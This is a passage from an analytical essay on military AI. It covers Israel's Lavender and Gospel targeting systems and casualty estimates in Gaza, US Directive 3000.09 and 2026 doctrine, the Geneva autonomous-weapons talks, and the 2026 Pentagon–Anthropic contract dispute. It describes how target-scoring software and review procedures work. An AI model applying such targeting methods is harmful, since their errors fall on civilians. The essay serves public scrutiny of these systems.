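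expected occupants = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents still present

The formula fails when people who flee one house crowd into another. On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military says it was aiming at a tunnel. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had stayed (a hypothetical figure), the formula would have estimated that three people were in the house. According to two surviving brothers, 52 were sheltering there, and at least 42 died.

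Sources outside the military partly support this account. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the organisation found in May 2024 in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently published it by mistake. The data seemed to belong to systems for tracking people's movements and projecting civilian harm by area. TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, from a Turkish state broadcaster, relays a Washington Post report on the planned bombing of 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted active phones and cleared the attack if less than 25% of the population seemed to be present. Soldiers told the Post that the software did not count children without phones or phones that were switched off.

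Starting in November 2023, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the phone model was producing badly wrong estimates. Israeli officers had little means of checking the estimates, because the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. Garlasco had described the same weakness in American practice.

### Lavender and the Gospel

An army has to identify low-ranking fighters before it can make much use of permission to bomb them. Israel began the war with a bank of targets that analysts had vetted, and the air force used up much of it within days.

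In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) describes how the military found more targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him about two systems: the Gospel, which marks buildings that militants supposedly use, and Lavender, which marks people. Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a cut-off, and anyone above it became a potential target. The head of Israel's signals intelligence unit recommended building such a machine in a book that lists clues that might raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phone or address, as people who have fled their homes in a war also do.

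The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which means it learns from confirmed examples of one class, here militants, and from a mass of unclassified people. It has no confirmed examples of civilians. According to an officer who worked with Lavender's developers, the examples of militants were unreliable because they included civil defence workers and employees of a Hamas-run ministry. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians.

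The cut-off also changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list peaked at about 37,000 names, and at times it included police officers and civil defence workers under a broader definition of a Hamas operative. As with the drone that flagged lorries, lowering the cut-off could make thousands more people liable to attack without any change to the order.

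The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check could not catch a man Lavender had marked by mistake, and B. said such mistakes often happened when a militant had given his phone to a relative.

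Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. B. first describes something like it, in which reviewers found that Lavender was usually right and stopped looking closely. But the officers also said the army asked them to treat the output as an order. If so, training reviewers to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because they had no time under the procedure to act on their doubts. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds per name takes about 206 hours, or about 21 hours for each of ten officers. At an hour per name, the same ten officers would need more than a year of ten-hour days.

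If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This is an illustration rather than a count of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. If the 10% came from a sample of 300 names, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate also applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample, and a lower cut-off would probably bring in a larger share of mistakes. As with the misread mourners, the casualty estimate leaves out anyone listed by mistake, and killing the civilians around him brings no military gain.

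### The military's denials and the state of the evidence

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In its longest reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own further restrictions. It also said that commanders use what they know before a strike to assess its military advantage and expected civilian harm, that they assess each strike individually, not by category, and that they do not strike when the harm would be excessive.

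The Israeli military "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that its policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war, that it investigates exceptional incidents and that it takes feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians. It added that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft systems calculated accurate release points for the rest. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians and using civilians as human shields.

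The military told Abraham that no kill list existed. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), it said in June 2024 that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and that an authorised officer must approve each target. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods had consistently followed the law in an unprecedented conflict. It also said its policy never allowed analysts to rely on a Lavender listing alone, and that superiors would have overruled any who did.

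| Reported figure | Basis | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 names | Four unnamed officers, in Abraham | No kill list existed |
| About 10% wrong | Unnamed officers describing an internal sample, in Abraham | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| About 20 seconds per review | One unnamed officer on his own work, in Abraham | Analysts must verify each target independently |
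| 15 or 20 civilians for a low-ranking target | Two unnamed officers, one for each figure, in Abraham; for 20, an order that officers verified, in Kingsley | The rules changed, but commanders assess each strike individually |

An Israeli officer's public remarks are hard to reconcile with the denial about prediction. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of the signals intelligence unit's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff rank the results and set a threshold. An article in the AI Incident Database also quotes an earlier military statement that acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

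The military has some support on other points. Kingsley describes Lavender as one of several databases of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's account than to Abraham's. He also found that some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role, while three officers said that in their units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military may therefore have required independent checks that some units did not carry out. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

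Later work has added detail without settling the disputed figures. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* still treats the 10% error rate as the officers' account rather than an audited result. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *Naza*, in which soldiers describe the army's targeting methods, won a prize at the Venice film festival. By August 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 73,000 dead. PBS reported that count when the Israeli military opened criminal investigations into the killings of Hind Rajab, a young girl, and of Palestinian paramedics.

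### Whether the software changed what the limits allowed

Commanders deliberately targeted low-ranking fighters at home, accepted up to 20 civilian deaths per strike and removed the daily limit. The training data, cut-off score, review time and method of counting residents are part of the system's design. One view is that the commanders' decisions explain nearly all the harm and that AI changed little.

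The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, supports this view. When Israel bombed his house in 2014, officers first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a one-ton bomb killed him and 20 members of his family without warning. Israel had known who he was for years, and on Abraham's account the army had not yet approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. The change came from the order of 7 October, which made warnings optional and raised the civilian-casualty limit. One of Abraham's officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, most of it also came before the army approved automatic use of the lists. But another officer said the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands some weeks later.

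B.'s experience also shows that the limit restricted strikes. He recalled a period when it fell to five and attacks became "really difficult", because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Kingsley reports no such drop in October, so it is uncertain when this period occurred.

The opposing view is that the same limit per strike permitted more deaths because software gave officers more targets to approve. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that its software proposed 100 targets in a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the military used to produce 50 a year. B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so without software it would have identified far fewer of them to attack under the new permission.

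A long target list also makes a limit easier to follow. An officer with thirty targets who finds too many civilians in a house has to wait or gather better intelligence. Another of Abraham's sources, C., said that when officers called off an attack, they moved to the next name because there were "another 36,000 waiting". The limit could still spare a family, but it no longer slowed the bombing. The pace also made the estimates less accurate. In November 2023 the air force bombed a house seven hours after officers had last checked their target's location. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

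Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an opinion piece in which Amy Neustein defends the automation. She argues that Israel had to work quickly because Hamas held hostages, other enemies threatened it and foreign governments wanted a shorter war. She adds that checking everything by hand might have pushed the army towards cruder methods, and that human analysts make mistakes too. B. made a similar point when he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But neither argument shows that reviews had to be as short as 20 seconds. The army could have used some of the time it saved to check fewer names more carefully, and RUSI judges that it used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

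The limits allowed an officer to approve a strike that he expected to kill 15 civilians, and the software helps explain how many such strikes came up for approval. Outsiders cannot tell how many deaths to attribute to each without records of which strikes began with a name from Lavender.

Whether anyone permitted the resulting deaths also varies. Commanders had accepted family deaths within the limit as incidental harm. The army had also, in effect, accepted the errors its sample revealed, since one officer told Abraham that he and his colleagues were willing to tolerate the margin of error. Abraham mentions no new sample for the lower cut-offs, so the army may have accepted their error rate without knowing it. If officers relied on the phone model for the Malaka house, they approved a strike that they expected to kill a handful of people but that killed at least 42. A stricter limit, such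 as five, would not have saved the family, because an estimate of three would still have passed.

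## State rules on autonomous weapons in Washington and Geneva

The Israeli limits applied to one strike at a time. Governments also make rules much earlier, when they decide which weapons their forces may develop and buy. The United States has had a written policy since 2012 that permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. In Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban some of them outright.

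The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that the changes from the 2012 version were minor. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he added, according to Breaking Defense. The text contains no such ban. It defines kinds of weapon, gives duties to the people who design and test them, and lists the officials who must approve them.

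### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the word "specific". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If a crew sees four tanks on a ridge and fires a homing missile at them, the missile is semi-autonomous, although it steers itself, because the crew chose those four tanks. If the crew instead sends the missile over a valley to attack any tank of that model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, even though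 the hardware may be identical. The crew has then chosen only a description, and the missile's software determines which objects fit it, so the missile could hit a lorry that the software misidentifies as a tank.

Under the definition, a weapon's class also depends partly on how crews are trained to use it. "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the selected targets. A missile can therefore move from one class to the other if crews change how they fire it.

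The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Horowitz said it also does not cover science and technology work, so researchers can experiment with target-selecting software before they need any of the directive's approvals.

A more contested gap is software that directs weapons but is not itself a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and commands many drones at once. It proposes counting any such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) agrees that the definitions need an update, but a more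 modest one.

Lavender proposed people to attack, and officers approved them. If an officer's approval counts as selecting the target, the strike that follows involves no autonomous weapon, whether the officer spent an hour on the name or 20 seconds. An American equivalent would then not need the directive's senior review. The definition depends only on whether an operator selected the target, and other clauses cover the quality of that selection.

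### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The most quoted of those clauses requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot. A commander may exercise that judgment hours earlier, by deciding where to switch the weapon on and how long to leave it on.

The department has not defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissue a missed opportunity to resolve the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association, an American research group, made the same complaint. A defender of the phrase can fairly reply that no single level of judgment suits both a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile and a drone circling a town all afternoon, but that doesn't explain why the department could not set a level for each.

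There is also a diplomatic reason to keep the phrase. CNAS (2023), in a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. Allies use similar language, such as the British "appropriate human oversight", which the Australian Army's website The Cove sets beside the American phrase.

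Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person must act before the weapon fires, but the directive sets conditions for weapons that fire without that step.

Another, more exact clause requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. This applies the strict default rule to time and place, since the weapon has no permission to attack outside those bounds. Engineers can implement this fairly easily, because a weapon can check the time and its position much more reliably than it can tell an ambulance from a pickup truck.

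### How much error the testing rules accept

The directive relies on testing to address the harder problem of identification. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unexpected behaviour. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. After the first round of operational tests, the services must test any further changes to make sure these have not weakened critical safety features.

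The directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to eliminate them. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. According to the glossary, acceptable levels do not mean the lowest possible risk, achieved "by never engaging targets".

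The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. If officials accept one unintended engagement in 200, and the weapon attacks 2,000 times over a war, they should expect about ten attacks on the wrong people or things. Nobody has permitted any of those ten attacks, even though officials accepted the rate. As with the drone that flagged lorries, even that acceptance holds only if the battlefield resembles the test range.

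The Pentagon's policy offers little support for the causal claim that AI does only the harm that someone has permitted. According to its opening lines, the directive is meant partly to reduce the failures that lead to unintended engagements. The Pentagon would not need such a directive if it believed its machines harmed only by permission.

### Who must sign, and when nobody has to

An autonomous weapon outside the directive's exemptions needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If the officials refuse, the directive's flow chart ends in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

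At the development stage, the three officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether the plans include adequate tests. At the fielding stage, they must verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, that somebody is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The development review comes later than its name suggests, because formal development usually begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design.

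Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

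Guns that shoot at incoming missiles, for example, are exempt because they must fire too quickly to wait for a human decision and they seldom target people. Exempt weapons still need tests, a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing system. Commanders need senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exempt role.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review and its checklist, so three people outside the programme no longer have to look at the evidence. The duties to test the weapon and examine its legality are set out in other parts of the directive and remain in force.

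Arms transfer rules set a separate procedure for selling a weapon abroad. Human Rights Watch objects that the United States would lose exclusive control over autonomous weapons once they left the country. A foreign buyer could use a weapon in places or against targets that the American reviewers had not considered.

American rules largely support the claim that military AI requires permission to harm. On paper, officials must deliberately approve any autonomous weapon before American forces receive it. But they approve a type of weapon for a range of missions, long before anyone knows whom it will attack.

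It is harder to establish how carefully the department follows its policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, among them tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than a directive. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The three uncertain answers still matter because Directive 3000.09 depends on monitoring to show when a weapon has drifted from what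 officials approved.

### The doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual for how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

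When a person initiates an attack, nothing happens until somebody acts, but when software initiates it and a person monitors, the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. A person monitoring who looks away, or who has four seconds to review forty tracks on the screen, lets the attack through by doing nothing. It is doubtful that this silence can count as explicit permission, although the commander who switched the system on has given broader permission for whatever follows.

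This part of the doctrine is a chapter about the future, and the same document warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, published weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

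Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The statement covers only current practice, so it is compatible with a doctrine about the future. It fits less well with the directive's exemption for supervised defences, which exists because some weapons do select and engage targets. The navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, though the official may not have counted such older automation as AI.

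The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have an unreleased one. The 2023 text remains the policy until a replacement takes effect.

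The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires testing and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not tell the Pentagon whether to keep the phrase about human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system would seem to meet this definition if a person watches a screen and can press stop, so the definition is easy to reconcile with the doctrine's "human monitoring". The memorandum also bars companies from being able to switch off or restrict AI that the forces rely on, in response to suppliers that had tried to set their own limits.

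Congress may also write rules, and a Senate committee has already approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have it operating by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

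### Legal review before anyone gives an order

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers carry out this review before there is a battle, a target or an order to fire, so it is one of the few points at which the law of war applies to a weapon's design. A reviewer can reject a weapon that even careful users could not aim at a military target. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires similar reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding, and must also review modifications.

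Legal reviews suit weapons that stay the same, such as a rifle, which will shoot the same way in ten years. For an autonomous weapon, the central legal question is whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians. The answer depends on its software, training data and surroundings, all of which can change after the review.

Suppose a drone wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles when the lawyers approve it. Engineers then update its software ten times to keep up with new enemy camouflage, and each update raises the number of wrong flags by 15%. No single update makes a large difference, but after the tenth, the drone wrongly flags about 4% of civilian vehicles, four times the rate the lawyers considered.

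The directive covers gradual changes to a weapon, if officials apply it properly. A modified weapon needs a new senior review when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the version officials approved. If an office compares each update only with the previous one, it will find only small changes and never ask for a review. It will notice the cumulative change if it keeps the original test results and repeats the same tests.

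The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. That makes sense because engineers need to be able to correct the weapon. But the faster they can change it, the more often someone must decide whether the last review still applies. A review can also become outdated when nobody has changed the weapon, if a unit uses it somewhere unlike the test range.

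Time pressure adds to the difficulty. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones, many of which probably fall under the exemption for supervised defences. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An engineer can usually tell whether a change to a radar-guided gun is material, but finding out whether retraining has materially changed a classifier may require new tests of the kind a review would have ordered.

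The memo also makes officials justify rejecting a request, whereas Directive 3000.09 makes them answer for approvals. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. There is good reason for these rules, because soldiers die when defences against drones arrive late.

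### The talks in Geneva

International negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Before the conference of November 2026, a group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. Their instructions left open whether it would be binding. The group's working drafts combined a ban on weapons that armed forces could not use lawfully with measures to preserve human judgment and control over the rest.

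The Red Cross has proposed a stricter version of this two-part plan. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict all others by requiring human supervision and limiting the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use. The prohibition on targeting people rests partly on a moral objection. Antonio Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

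The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty. Both have argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons because it forbids indiscriminate attacks by any means. American officials add that better technology can spare civilians, and the June memorandum also says AI enables "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules were written for commanders who judge each attack, and do not settle how much of that judgment they may delegate in advance. The vagueness of "appropriate levels" lends their argument some support.

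The November conference ended in a compromise. Anews reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or have some other legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had just supported a call for negotiations. That vote would have been enough to start them under majority rule, but consensus lets the countries with the most advanced weapons programmes keep a veto. No treaty will deal specifically with autonomous weapons until 2028 at the earliest.

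### Permitting a use and prohibiting a design

The American directive and the Red Cross proposal overlap more than the public argument suggests. The table applies both to five invented systems.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor can stop it | No senior review, but tests and a legal review | Lawful within restrictions |
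| A drone that searches a marked area for tanks | Senior review, twice | Lawful within restrictions |
| A drone that searches the same area for armed people | Senior review, twice | Prohibited |
| A drone whose choice of targets testers cannot predict | Should fail its tests and review | Prohibited |
| Software that lists people for officers to approve | No senior review, if the officer counts as selecting the target | Outside the ban, because a person decides |

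The sharpest disagreement is over drones that hunt people. American officials could approve one if it passed its tests, or waive the review in an emergency, whereas the treaty would bar any official from approving it. This is the main appeal of banning a design, because permission given carefully in peacetime can widen in a war, as the Israeli casualty limits did within hours on 7 October 2023. A ban also protects people from errors that nobody has measured, because the weapon that would make them does not exist.

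The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons offers a precedent in its 1995 protocol, which bans laser weapons designed specifically to blind people permanently. States adopted the protocol before such weapons were in general use. It does not cover incidental blindness from lawful lasers, such as rangefinders, so even this ban on a design depends on what the designers intended.

Autonomous weapons make that problem worse, because the forbidden feature may exist only in software. A drone that searches for tanks and one that searches for people can have the same airframe, camera and warhead. An inspector could not tell them apart without seeing the software, and a unit could install the other version overnight. The ban on unpredictable weapons has a different weakness, because someone must decide how much unpredictability is too much, using the kind of test evidence that the Pentagon's reviewers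 already ask for.

If Washington withholds approval from an autonomous weapon, it stops only American forces from using it. CSIS describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on the battlefield, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement. CSIS uses this to argue for American experiments. The same reasoning supports a treaty equally well, because a rule that also bound Russia would remove the disadvantage of caution. But Russia can block consensus in Geneva, so Washington can count only on its own restraint.

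## The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

Officials in Washington approve the weapons American forces use, but much of the AI those forces want comes from companies that set their own conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon disputed two of these conditions with Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Anthropic refused to permit certain uses, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it from military work and bought from its competitors.

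### From bans to exceptions

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic instead added exceptions for selected government customers to its policy, and Meta did something similar in the licence for its downloadable models. In von Wright's terms, OpenAI and Google created weak permissions by removing bans, while Anthropic gave strong permissions by stating what customers could do.

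According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes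 from logistics to warfighting. All four contracts also provide for data sharing between the companies and the military. A company working under these terms helps design a military system, so it has more influence over any harm the system does than a company that sells a finished product.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only such model on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Valinsky, in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used it to support operations in the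 Iran war. These second-hand accounts don't establish how close Claude came to a decision to kill, since "support" could mean summarising reports or ranking targets.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for language models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

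The clause follows the permissive default rule, under which anything not prohibited is allowed, so it covers even uses that neither side has thought of. A company that signs it has permitted harm, but only in general terms and in advance, as an American declaration that a force is hostile permits each later shot at that force.

Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would contradict its values.

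In Michael's less favourable account of the talks, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Arkin's governor also let people override a prohibition, but the military held both keys, whereas Anthropic would have held one under the arrangement Michael describes.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private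 companies, makes military decisions, but said that the technology could not safely support some uses.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter reached the company the same day.

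### The companies that signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

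On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection to put their tools on its classified networks. According to Valinsky, the Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The public knows much less about the terms the other companies accepted than about OpenAI's. By September The Intercept had obtained only OpenAI's contract for classified deployment and was still waiting for the government to release the rest.

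The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael also said that users of Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform run by the contractor Palantir, had switched months earlier and preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He is a party to the dispute and had reason to play down Claude's value, but nobody seems to have reported a military task that stopped because Anthropic withheld permission. The control claim clearly fails here, because other suppliers agreed when Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon could do the same things as before.

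### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may do so.

Anthropic won under the first law. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures in March and struck most of them down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's entire written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation.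 By the time of the August ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and both sides accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

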